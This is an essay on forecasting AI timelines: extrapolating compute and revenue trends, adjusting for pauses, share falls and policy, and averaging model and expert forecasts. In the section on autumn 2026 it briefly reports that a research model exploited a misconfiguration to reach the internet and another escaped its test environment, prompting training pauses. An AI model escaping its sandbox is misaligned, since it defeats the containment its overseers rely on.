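If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest run in two years will use 16 to 25 times as much computation as today's. Spending has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra and Davidson with more or less predicting the huge build-out of data centres, so extrapolating such a trend over two years should be reliable. Forecasters can best use their knowledge of construction plans to check the result. If the data centres now being planned and built couldn't supply that much computation, they should lower the forecast.

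The trend is also the better starting point for forecasting a benchmark, provided its past scores come from well-prepared AI systems. Pimpale and colleagues had no such scores for RE-Bench, and their formula failed. If a benchmark is new or scores are close to the maximum, the forecast has to rely more on judgment. The forecaster must also choose how much history to use. In early 2026, that choice alone could more than double a year-end forecast of METR's time horizon.

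AI companies have only a few years of sales history and keep changing their products and prices, so last year's revenue growth may be a poor guide to next year's. Specific knowledge can help, but it is often hard to interpret. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of its Astra model was straining its computing capacity. This suggests that demand is strong but that OpenAI can turn only some of it into sales. Someone who knows the company's contracts and capacity might be able to say which matters more. An outsider should stay near the trend and give a wide range, because the AI Digest respondents' ranges for revenue were too narrow.

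The most important number for predicting full automation of coding is the uplift required for an Automated Coder. Modellers can estimate how fast coding uplift is growing, but the required level is a guess because nobody has seen an Automated Coder. The extrapolation is also longer than the record it is based on, since uplift minus 1 grew by 3.6 doublings in Anthropic's surveys and must grow by another 4.2 under Kokotajlo's inputs.

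Titotal wanted strong conceptual reasons for such a model, or a successful check against data, before anyone based decisions on it. Lifland replied that any forecast covering all the important factors needs some intuitive estimates, and that publishing them in a model at least makes the reasoning visible. Lifland is right that abandoning the model would not remove the guesses, but calculating with them doesn't make them more accurate. The forecaster should therefore use the model to work out what the guesses imply, and take responsibility for the final date.

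Boehm thought models were useful for comparing scenarios even when their totals were wrong. Jørgensen replied that he had seen no evidence for this, and that isolating the effect of one variable may require an even better model than estimating the total. Boehm then cited a survey of 16 managers who buy software and 28 professional cost estimators. For analysing risks and sensitivity, the groups rated models 3.6 and 3.8 on average, on a scale where 3 meant that models contributed as much as human judgment. These ratings show that people find models useful, but not that the analyses are right. Cotra's forecast supports Jørgensen's doubts, since her largest error was in algorithmic progress, yet varying it within her range barely moved the date.

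The question of explosive growth, meaning world output growing by more than 15% a year, does poorly on every check. Nobody has data on how output responds once AI can do most work, and even the XPT's superforecasters contradicted themselves about it. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* describes facing a similar problem in 2015, when they had to estimate the market for carbon fibre in cars ten years later. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The commenter explained this in their report and, instead of giving an estimate, described possible paths and how to respond to each. An organisation planning for explosive growth could do the same, adding a wide range of dates if it needs dates.

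A poor forecast is no reason to assume that the event is far away. Alexander calls this mistake the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. If nobody can predict the date well, the event could come earlier or later than expected.

### What the models leave out in autumn 2026

Compute-based models usually have no input for events such as a safety scare or a fall in share prices, but correcting them after every dramatic event risks adding more errors than it removes. Dawes, Faust and Meehl described this problem in clinicians, who saw too many exceptions when they were free to overrule a statistical rule and made more wrong corrections than right ones. A forecaster can reduce the risk by estimating the size of each event's effect before changing the date, and by checking whether the trend already includes it.

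OpenAI stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model exploited a misconfiguration and got some access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened security and barred internet access before resuming. Even if every company had stopped training and made no progress for those eleven days, the Automated Coder would arrive only eleven days later. METR's time horizon, which doubles every 3.6 months, would be about 7% lower, a difference far too small for METR to measure.

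Repeated pauses would matter more. The September pause was the second in three months, and OpenAI expects to need others, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian news report. If every leading company lost two weeks each quarter, or about 15% of its working time, Kokotajlo's 21 months to the Automated Coder would become about 25. Security rules that permanently slowed all research by 5% would add about a month to the 21, more than the September pause would.

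The pauses are also evidence for earlier dates. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, also cited preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. A forecaster who moves the date later because of the pause should also consider what the model's abilities imply. But if the trend already includes Astra's test scores, adjusting the date for those abilities would count the scores twice.

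The fall in AI shares could slow spending. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that the main index of chip shares fell by a quarter over October and November. Suppose the fall cuts yearly growth in training spending from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold for two years. Developers would then have about 0.44 orders of magnitude less computation than they would have had otherwise, which would take about five months to make up at 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute. If the chance of such a cut is 20%, the expected delay is about one month. Less money for experiments could also slow algorithmic progress and lengthen the delay, but companies have already ordered many of the chips they will use in the next year, which would shorten it.

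The same assumptions matter much more for a forecast of spending itself. In the slower case, spending would grow 2.25-fold over two years instead of 6.25-fold. A forecaster who takes that risk seriously should lower the forecast's 10th percentile a lot, even though expected growth would fall by only 13%, to 5.45-fold.

Shortages of power and equipment need different treatment because they build up slowly. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030, but says that shortages of grid connections, chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding back growth. The article adds that planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what their grids can support. Forecasters who add up announced projects should therefore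 discount them heavily. Those who extrapolate measured growth have less to correct, since companies achieved that growth despite earlier shortages.

Over a longer period, however, the power shortage could break the trend. At 4.5-fold yearly growth, the largest training run would use about 410 times as much computation after four years. If energy efficiency improves by 35–60% a year, as fast as hardware's cost-effectiveness, a run of the same length would need roughly 60 to 120 times as much power. With total data-centre electricity only doubling, developers would have to devote a rapidly growing share of it to one run. This is a good reason to trust the trend for two years but not for five.

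Proposals to limit AI's abilities could have the largest effect but are also the hardest to predict. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits that would change over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). In September, Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though Siddiqui noted that agreement might be difficult. In the US Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government restrict how fast AI's abilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) notes that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the bill became law this month, those measures would start in June 2028, a month after the date that Kokotajlo's inputs give for the Automated Coder.

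The AI Futures Project's dates include none of this. Since August 2026, the project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier notes implied some allowance for deliberate slowdowns, but some authors had assumed there would be none, so the earlier and later dates are not strictly comparable. Anyone who wants a real-world date has to judge how policy will change the pace of development.

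With Halstead's settings, the model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance of binding limits before then, and that they would reduce the 70% to 30%. The real-world probability is then 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 60%. Governments and companies are more likely to act if AI is advancing quickly, which lowers the result slightly. For example, suppose limits are just as effective, but their chance is one in three in futures where the Automated Coder would otherwise arrive by then and one in twenty in the rest. The probability is then about 57%.

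A ten-point change is worth making. The September pause and the fall in shares justify moving the coding date by a month or two at most, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. These events all point towards later dates, and a forecaster who collects only such news will repeat Cotra's mistake of making every cautious adjustment in the same direction. But in August, Halstead cited preliminary results as a reason to expect the Automated Coder sooner. Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts at judging which research is worth pursuing, on tasks with checkable answers, and the forecasting model doesn't track that measure.

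### How far the comparison with software holds

Software projects end within months or years, and people can then see how many hours they took. Transformative AI has never been built, so no modeller can fit a model to past cases of it and no forecaster has had feedback on predicting it. Boehm noted that early software estimates can be wrong by a factor of two to four because the requirements and solutions aren't yet clear, and Jørgensen advised companies in 2014 to avoid estimates based on highly incomplete information. A software company can follow that advice by waiting, but governments planning for AI often can't wait until they know more.

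Software developers usually estimate work that they or their colleagues will do. They know the people and the code, and can sometimes meet an estimate by dropping features. Most members of an AI panel forecast work at companies they have never seen from the inside, so they probably gain much less from context than developers do. Leaders of AI companies have inside knowledge and some influence over the result, but they also have an incentive to impress investors.

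In software, experts and models often made different mistakes, so averaging their forecasts could help. But AI forecasters and modellers use the same charts from METR and Epoch AI, and they read each other's forecasts. One participant in the discussion of *Broad Timelines* tries to avoid "deference cascades", in which people adopt one another's numbers, by stating probabilities closer to what they would believe without deferring to others. The participant concedes that this independent view is hard to separate from deference, because it also comes from talking to many people.

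*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that breaking a question into parts helps only if the forecaster understands the parts. The post gives the example of estimating the number of car dealerships in the United States from five rough figures. Those figures imply about 6,000 dealerships, but the post puts the real number at 60,000. Normally, if each of five guesses is wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is wrong by a factor of between four and five. But a single guess with no connection to reality can ruin the estimate, and averaging several such guesses doesn't fix the problem.

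Compute-based models can tolerate more error in the training requirement than the dealership example suggests, because effective compute grows so fast. At 10.7-fold yearly growth, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about a year. By Alexander's figures, Cotra expected 3.6-fold growth, at which the same error would move the date by about 1.8 years. The objection is much stronger if present methods could not produce transformative AI with any amount of compute, since the correct requirement would then be infinite.

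The software lesson that applies best to AI forecasting is to fit a model to data from the kind of system or task it will predict. Two clear failures in AI forecasting, Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and the formula's RE-Bench score, both came from data on the wrong kind of system or task. However, only the growth rates can be fitted to the right data, and the amount of compute needed for transformative AI will remain a guess until somebody builds it.

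The argument that judgment does better in unstable conditions is weaker for AI. The pace of progress did change around 2024, when AI systems began to compute for longer before answering. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* estimates that GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A model based only on training computation would have missed some of that improvement. But people didn't adapt faster than a refitted trend, which predicted METR's time horizon better than Cotra did. A commenter on the same post doubts that the change will matter much in the long run, because letting AI compute for longer soon costs more than hiring people.

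Feedback on past forecasts also matters, but only if the questions were similar. Superforecasters had shown their skill at forecasting world affairs, yet they gave lower probabilities than experts did to the XPT's four surprising AI results.

Critics can fairly say that the software evidence is too weak to support these conclusions. *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) says that most academic work on the subject uses tiny data sets and calls it "essentially fake research", though it singles out Jørgensen as the one person doing good work. The 2007 review drew on only 16 studies. Defenders can reply that the same conditions appear in research on medicine and business, so they probably have more to do with how people and formulas work than with software. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a method when the answer will be known within a year or two, but for transformative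 AI, the software research offers better reasons to doubt both methods than to prefer either.

Some critics of compute-based models would rely on individual insight instead. A comment on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* tells of a retired engineer who studies a failing machine for an hour, marks one spot with chalk and charges $500: $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. On this view, a 169-page report like Cotra's is the $5 part, and the more valuable knowledge was in Yudkowsky's informal argument for earlier dates. Yudkowsky was closer on the date. But the engineer's customer can find out the same day whether the machine works. Even with records of finished tasks, it is hard to tell which of two developers will estimate more accurately, and there are no such records for AI timelines.

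## Averaging model and judgment

A forecaster with no good reason to trust a model's forecast over a panel's, or the reverse, can average the two. In tests across many fields, the average has nearly always been more accurate than the typical forecast in it. The size of the gain depends mostly on whether the forecasts have different errors, which is doubtful for forecasts of transformative AI.

### Why averages do well

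Suppose a model predicts that a milestone will arrive in 2030 and a panel predicts 2040. If it arrives in 2035, each forecast is off by five years and their average is exactly right. If it arrives in 2045, the forecasts are off by 15 and 5 years and their average is off by 10, which is also the expected error from picking one of the two at random. Measured in years, the average's error is never larger than the expected error from random picking, and it is smaller whenever the forecasts fall on opposite sides of the outcome, which forecasters call bracketing.

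A 1969 paper by Bates and Granger popularized combining forecasts. One of its examples, which *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces, averages two statistical forecasts of the miles airline passengers flew in 1953. Clemen's *Combining forecasts* (1989) listed more than 200 works on the subject and called the results "virtually unanimous" in favour of combining.

Averaging also did well in forecasting competitions. In the 1982 M-competition, which tested many methods on 1,001 time series, a simple average beat the individual methods, according to *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022). In the later M4 competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data, against far more elaborate entries.

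Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, collected 30 comparisons in which equal-weight averages cut the error by 3% to 24%, with a mean of 12.5%. The absence of losses is expected, because Armstrong compared each average with the typical error of its components. On the usual measures an average can't do worse than that, though it can easily do worse than the best component.

In a study of earnings forecasts for 96 firms, averaging two sets of analysts' judgments cut the error by 0.6%, averaging two extrapolations cut it by 2.1%, and averaging a judgment with an extrapolation cut it by 5.2%. This is modest but direct support for pairing a model with human judgment instead of with another model.

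Armstrong also expected larger gains at longer range, where uncertainty is greater. In one study, the gain rose from 4% at nine months to 10% at eighteen, but in another, on consumer products, it was about 16% at both one year and five years. Neither study is much evidence about forecasts for 2050.

### The best weight for each forecast

The best weights for two forecasts depend on how accurate each one is and how similar their mistakes are. Call the model's typical error σm and the judge's σj (strictly, these are standard deviations). The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If neither forecast is systematically too high or too low, this weight gives the smallest average squared error:

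weight on judge = (σm² − ρσmσj) ÷ (σm² + σj² − 2ρσmσj)

The model gets the rest. The average squared error, or error variance, is then

σm²σj²(1 − ρ²) ÷ (σm² + σj² − 2ρσmσj)

The table sets the error variance of the model alone at 100:

| Judge's typical error | ρ | Best weight on judge | Variance, best weights | Variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's | 0 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
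| Same as the model's | 0.8 | 50% | 90 | 90 |
| Twice the model's | 0 | 20% | 80 | 125 |
| Twice the model's | 0.5 | 0% | 100 | 175 |

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation is 0.8, averaging cuts the variance by only 10% and the typical error by 5%. In the last row, the judge gets no weight because the numerator of the weight formula is 1 − 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 0. A judge who is just as inaccurate but independent of the model would get a weight of 20%.

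The last column shows the risk of averaging by default. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, an equal average beats the model alone only when the judge's typical error is less than 1.3 times the model's. At a correlation of 0.8, the limit is about 1.1 times. So when two forecasts share most of their mistakes, averaging them gains little if they are equally good, and if one is clearly worse, the average is less accurate than the better forecast alone.

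The formula also assumes that neither source is biased. If both are biased in the same direction, as in the software study where every estimate was more than three times too high, no choice of weights between 0 and 100% will correct the bias.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In practice, simple averages of forecasts have repeatedly been more accurate than averages with weights estimated from past errors, even though in theory the estimated weights should do better. Economists call this the "forecast combination puzzle". *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces the name to Stock and Watson (2004).

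*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports Smith and Wallis's explanation that estimating weights adds error, which outweighs the improvement if the true best weights are nearly equal. For example, suppose two equally accurate forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, but in a short record the judge's typical error happens to look 20% larger than the model's. The formula then gives the judge a weight of 8% instead of 50%, and the error variance rises from 90 to 97, which loses most of the benefit of combining.

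Clemen reports that weights that account for estimated correlations have performed badly, and that ignoring the correlations is usually better. In the same example, ignoring them would give the judge a weight of 41%. The correlation still limits how much averaging can improve accuracy, but a short record gives a poor estimate of it.

Moderate mistakes in the weights also reduce accuracy very little. If the best split is 50:50 and the correlation is 0.8, a 70:30 split raises the variance only from 90 to 91.6. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) similarly finds that, for forecast combinations in general, two sets of weights must be surprisingly different before their accuracy differs meaningfully.

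Past accuracy can still justify unequal weights where the record is long and stable. Armstrong cites a study of company earnings in which weights based on past accuracy reduced the error from 56% to 52.8%. But among twelve American economic forecasting services, the rankings for 1971 were negatively related to those for 1972. Armstrong suggests averaging the weights implied by the record with equal weights.

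There is no record of past errors in forecasts of transformative AI, so any unequal weights have to come from judgment. In a laboratory study that Armstrong describes, people who had poor feedback on their sources' accuracy chose weights that did worse than equal ones, while people with good feedback did better. Feedback on AI timeline forecasts is clearly poor. When emotions are involved, Armstrong also advises choosing the weights before looking at the forecasts, since people tend to favour whichever forecast supports what they already believe.

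### Half model, half manager

The best-known test of averaging a model's forecast with a person's is a business study, *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990). It covered five forecasting situations, each with a simple statistical model built from a company's database and forecasts by the company's managers. Blattberg and Hoch measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, and checked the results by cross-validation, which tests a formula on cases not used to fit it.

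The combination beat both the model and the managers in all five situations. Its R² was on average 0.09 higher than that of the better of the two, a 16% improvement, which implies that the better source accounted for roughly 56% of the variation and the combination for about 65%. Blattberg and Hoch also examined a rule of thumb that needs no fitting, 50% model and 50% manager.

This evidence is stronger than most because the comparison is with the better source rather than the typical one. But it comes from only five situations, and from companies that repeatedly forecast the same kind of thing. In *On the relative importance of linear model and human judge(s)*, Seifert and Hadida (2013) objected that research on the 50:50 rule had ignored the structure of the task, the judges' expertise and the number of judges. They recruited 92 music industry professionals and 88 postgraduate students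 for a field experiment on these factors.

AI forecasters have usually seen the models, so two other studies are more relevant. Armstrong describes one in which managers saw a statistical model's forecasts of attendance at 15 performing-arts events before making their own. The model was off by 31.2% and the managers by 34.8%, but a simple average of the two was off by only 28.9%. The managers evidently knew something useful but gave it too much weight.

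The larger study is *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009), which covers a Dutch company's monthly sales of individual pharmaceutical products. A program at headquarters sent forecasts to about fifty experts in 37 countries, who then made their own. For each country and each of twelve forecast horizons, the study compared the accuracy of 21 weightings of the program's and the expert's forecasts. In 89% of the 444 cases, the most accurate weighting was a mixture of the two, and the average best weight was close to 50%.

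The 89% figure overstates the case for combining because the researchers chose each weighting after seeing the outcomes. With 19 mixtures to choose from, one will often fit past data better than either forecast alone. The bracketing figures don't depend on that choice. At short horizons, the model's and the expert's forecasts fell on opposite sides of actual sales only about 27% of the time, and in about 35% of cases the expert had moved away from the model in the wrong direction. The best weights were closer to equal where bracketing was more common.

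### Judges who have already read the model

Averaging a model's forecast with the forecast of somebody who has already taken the model into account counts the model twice. Suppose a model gives AGI a 70% chance by some date. A forecaster thinks the model's assumptions are 40% likely to be right, and would give AGI a 20% chance if they are wrong. Her overall probability is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%, or 40%. Somebody who averages her 40% with the model's 70% gets 55%, which is the answer she would have given if she had thought the assumptions were 70% likely to be right.

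If a share *k* of a judge's forecast comes from the model, an equal average of the two gives the model (1 + *k*) ÷ 2 of the total weight. To bring the model back to half, the judge's forecast needs a weight of 0.5 ÷ (1 − *k*), which is two-thirds when *k* is 0.25. Once *k* reaches a half, the judge's forecast already gives the model at least half the weight, and averaging it with the model adds more.

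Public forecasts don't come with a value of *k*. Someone running a small panel can avoid the problem by collecting the estimates before anyone sees the model, or by asking each person for the probability they would give if the model's assumptions were wrong. *Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts*, a paper on why averages work even when experts are biased, similarly splits an expert's forecast into a part that an equation can reproduce and a part that reflects intuition, and only the second part can give a modeller new information.

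People who have never seen the model may still share its errors, because they look at the same charts. Adding forecasters doesn't help much when their errors are highly correlated. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.8, averaging two forecasts leaves 90% of a single forecast's error variance, averaging ten leaves 82%, and averaging 1,900, about the number of forecasters on the Metaculus question, leaves 80%.

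Stock analysts draw on similar information and know each other's forecasts. In one study that Armstrong cites, the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.92. Averaging about five of the forecasts reduced the error from 24.7% to 22.7%.

### Getting two forecasts ready

Before averaging, the forecaster has to make sure both numbers refer to the same event, conditions and date. This can mean removing a condition, converting the date when a system becomes affordable into the date when it arrives, or accounting for the effects of policy.

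Each forecast should then become a curve that gives a probability for every year. If a source publishes only a few points, straight lines between them are usually good enough within the range they cover. Epoch AI fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that also extends beyond the published points, but warns that the extension is partly subjective.

The forecaster averages the two forecasts' probabilities for each year and takes the median of the combined forecast. Averaging the two medians is unreliable because a forecast that never reaches 50% has no median, and one with a median after 3000, like one of the models in Epoch AI's review, would move the average centuries later.

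### Averaging probabilities or odds

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability to odds, raises the odds to the power of the forecast's weight, multiplies the results and converts the product back to a probability. For forecasts of 1% and 50% with equal weights, the linear pool gives 25.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9.1%, because the odds are 0.0101 and 1 and their geometric mean is 0.1005.

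The methods differ most when one forecast is close to 0% or 100%, because a single extreme forecast can move the geometric mean a long way. A forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean 0%, whatever the other forecasts are. In the linear pool, the same forecast lowers the average only in proportion to its weight.

Epoch AI combined the models' forecasts using the linear pool, because each model starts from different assumptions. If each model's weight is the probability that its assumptions are right, the overall probability is the weighted sum of the models' forecasts. Epoch AI combined the judgmental forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, on the grounds that these forecasts are all-things-considered views and that forecasters generally regard this method as best practice.

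The argument for the linear pool doesn't quite fit a model paired with a judge, because it requires a forecast that assumes the model is wrong, and a judge's overall forecast also allows for the model being right. If the judge can give a forecast that assumes the model is wrong, the forecaster should use the linear pool and weight the model by the probability that it is right. If only the overall forecast is available, the forecaster could calculate both averages. If they are far apart, one of the sources is very confident, and the forecaster should find out why before choosing an average.

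Neither averaging method adds evidence together. If two people start from 50% and each moves to 80% after learning unrelated facts, both methods give 80%. But someone who knew both sets of facts should be at about 94%, because the two odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1.

### A worked case from 2023

Epoch AI's review gives enough detail to test all of this. Eight staff members rated how likely each model's assumptions and methods were to be essentially accurate, and how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated. Epoch AI averaged their ratings to get the weights:

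| Forecast | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | | |
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Phase transitions (past jumps in economic growth) | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Insights (the pace of research discoveries) | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% |
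| Epoch AI's average | | 8% | 27% | 54% |
| **Judgments** | | | | |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 28% | 60% | 89% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 29% | 63% | 83% |
| Cotra's own forecast | 0.17 | 15% | 60% | 97% |
| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 24% | 44% | 67% |
| AI Impacts survey | 0.08 | 12% | 40% | 74% |
| Epoch AI's average | | 25% | 57% | 88% |

Averaging the models' forecasts directly from this table gives slightly different figures, 6.3% for 2030 and 28.9% for 2050, because Epoch AI fitted a curve to each forecast before averaging. The fitted curves don't pass exactly through the published points.

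Epoch AI stopped at two separate averages. Combining them with equal weights gives:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 8% | 27% | 54% |
| Judgments | 25% | 57% | 88% |
| Linear pool | 16.5% | 42% | 71% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 14.5% | 41% | 75% |

For 2050, the odds of the two averages are 0.27 ÷ 0.73 = 0.37 and 0.57 ÷ 0.43 = 1.33. Their geometric mean is 0.70, which converts to a probability of 0.70 ÷ 1.70 = 41%. The choice of method changes the 2050 figure by one percentage point and the others by two to four.

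At these dates, Epoch AI's averages depend more on the weights than on the method of averaging, although Epoch AI warned that they were sensitive to both and more so to the method. Averaging the models with the geometric mean of odds lowers the recomputed 2050 figure from 29% to 24%. Using one staff member's weights instead of the average weights gives between 16% and 41%, depending mostly on how much that person trusted biological anchors. The average of the judgmental forecasts for 2050 varies much less, staying between 54% and 59% whichever staff member's weights are used.

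The forecasts also overlap, because Cotra derived hers from the biological anchors model and Karnofsky kept his close to it. In an equal combination, the model has a weight of 25%, Cotra 8.5% and Karnofsky 6%, so about 40% of the total depends on the biological anchors report. Samotsvety and Metaculus forecasters had probably read it too. The report got the rate of algorithmic progress wrong, and that error would have affected much of the combined figure.

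### Should a prior count as much as a posterior?

Epoch AI describes the models as roughly "prior-forming" and the judgments as "posterior-forming". A prior is a probability before considering some evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. On this view, the two shouldn't get equal weight, because the forecasters already started from something like the models and then added what else they knew.

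An equal average discards part of the judges' extra evidence. Going from the models' 27% to the judges' 57% multiplies the odds by 3.6, so the judges must have thought that this evidence favoured an early arrival by that factor. The combined figure of 41% multiplies the models' odds by only 1.9, the square root of 3.6. A reader who trusted the judges' evidence would have no reason to discount it and should use 57%.

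The argument holds only if the judges started near 27% and their extra evidence was good. Nobody recorded their starting estimates. They also influenced each other, so part of the jump may be one opinion that several of them repeated. That would be a reason to give more weight to a model that few of them had used, such as semi-informative priors, even though it leaves out most of what people know about AI.

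Giving the judgments well over half the weight would have been a sensible compromise for this set of forecasts. With three-quarters of the weight on the judgments, the linear pool for 2050 is 49.5%. Forecasts have since moved much earlier, so judged by current opinion, including the models moved the average in the wrong direction. However, this is only one case, and the outcome is still unknown.

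### The same exercise with 2026 forecasts

Current forecasts from the AI Futures Model and LEAP's expert survey can't be meaningfully averaged as published, because they cover different events under different conditions. With Halstead's settings, the model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, if nobody deliberately slows development. The experts LEAP surveyed in April and May 2026 gave AGI an unconditional chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

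The forecaster has to guess how likely AGI, as LEAP defines it, would be after each possible date for the Automated Coder. These guesses are only an illustration:

| Automated Coder arrives | Model's probability | AGI by 2039 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 75% | 90% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 20% | 50% | 85% |
| Later or never | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Overall | | 63.5% | 85% |

Next comes the allowance for policy. Suppose there is a 25% chance of binding limits on AI, which would reduce the overall figures to 35% and 65%. The probabilities become 0.75 × 63.5 + 0.25 × 35, or 56%, for 2039, and 80% for 2050. Both sources now refer to the same event without conditions:

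| | By 2039 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Model, converted | 56% | 80% |
| LEAP experts | 20% | 40% |
| Linear pool | 38% | 60% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 36% | 62% |

With straight lines between the two dates, both methods give a median of about 2045. LEAP's own unconditional median is about 2057.

The guesses in the conversion matter far more than the method of averaging. Someone who doubts that automated coding would soon extend to other work might cut the 2039 column to 40%, 25% and 5%, and the figure under binding limits to 20%. Those changes would lower the model's converted probability to 30% and the average to 25%. The forecaster should publish the guesses with the result, since readers are more likely to disagree with them than with the arithmetic.

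The weights matter here too, because the sources are so far apart. Giving the model two-thirds of the weight raises the linear pool for 2039 from 38% to 44%. LEAP's recent forecasts were too low, which is some reason to favor the model. But the model also underestimated recent progress, and averaging can't correct an error that both sources make in the same direction.

The choice of judges could change the result most. Metaculus users expect their version of AGI by April 2030, which implies more than a 50% chance by 2039. If that probability also holds for LEAP's definition, averaging their forecast with the model's gives more than 53%, compared with 38% for the pair above. Metaculus forecasts are more up to date than LEAP's, but the users have probably seen the AI Futures Project's dates, so the average may partly count the model twice.

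## Adjusting a model by judgment and feeding judgments into it

Averaging requires two finished forecasts, but a forecaster who has only a model can still add judgment by changing the model's output or asking people to estimate some of its inputs. Companies have changed the output of sales and economic models for decades, so there is good evidence on when that helps. The evidence on inputs comes mostly from one experiment with the XPT's forecasts.

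### Which adjustments help

In many companies, a program forecasts next month's sales, and staff then decide whether to change the number. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, the changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

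*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier article on the project, gives the size of these effects. Excluding the fourth company, a retailer, the changes cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. If staff had been allowed only to lower forecasts, the changes would have cut it by more than 20 points. Over a third of the increases were in the wrong direction, as when someone raises a forecast from 600 units to 650 and the company sells 580.

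Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism for the bad increases. They think large changes do better because a manager who makes one has to answer for it if it fails, and so usually waits for a good reason, such as a sales promotion that the program doesn't account for. Managers seemed to make many small changes mainly to show that they had looked at the forecast. If this explanation is right, a large change is a sign of good information, and enlarging a change made without a good reason would only make the forecast worse.

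Later studies are less favourable to adjustment. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically helped for only just over half of the products. They found little evidence that staff made good use of information the program lacked, and staff often seemed to react to irrelevant cues. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million forecasts that an AI system made for a European retailer. On average, staff adjustments did not improve these forecasts. Staff made many large increases, which were often wrong, and fewer large decreases, which were usually better.

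Economic forecasting gives a better result for judgment. In 1990 McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, obtained both the raw output of four well-known models of the American economy and the forecasts their owners published after adjusting it. He measured each adjustment with a ratio:

J = (published forecast − model's forecast) ÷ (outcome − model's forecast)

If J is 1, the adjustment removes the model's error exactly. If J is between 0 and 2, the published forecast is closer to the outcome than the model's was. For 841 forecasts one quarter ahead, the results were:

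| J | Effect of the adjustment | Share of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Wrong direction | 26% |
| 0 to 1 | Helped, but was too small | 46% |
| 1 to 2 | Helped, but was too large | 17% |
| Above 2 | Right direction, but so large that it did harm | 11% |

Adjustments helped more than 60% of the time. McNees nevertheless concluded that the forecasters adjusted too much, because a smaller change would have been better in 54% of cases. In nearly half of those cases, the change was in the wrong direction, so it would have been best to make none. Forecasters can't tell beforehand which adjustments will go in the wrong direction, so it is reasonable to make all of them somewhat smaller.

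Adjustments became less useful the further ahead the forecast. They lowered the average error for 18 of 21 economic variables at one quarter, 14 at a year and 11 at two years. McNees thought forecasters had extra information mainly about the present, such as monthly figures that a quarterly model ignores. But the longer-range results rest on only a few overlapping periods, and two of the four forecasters did as well at two years as at one quarter.

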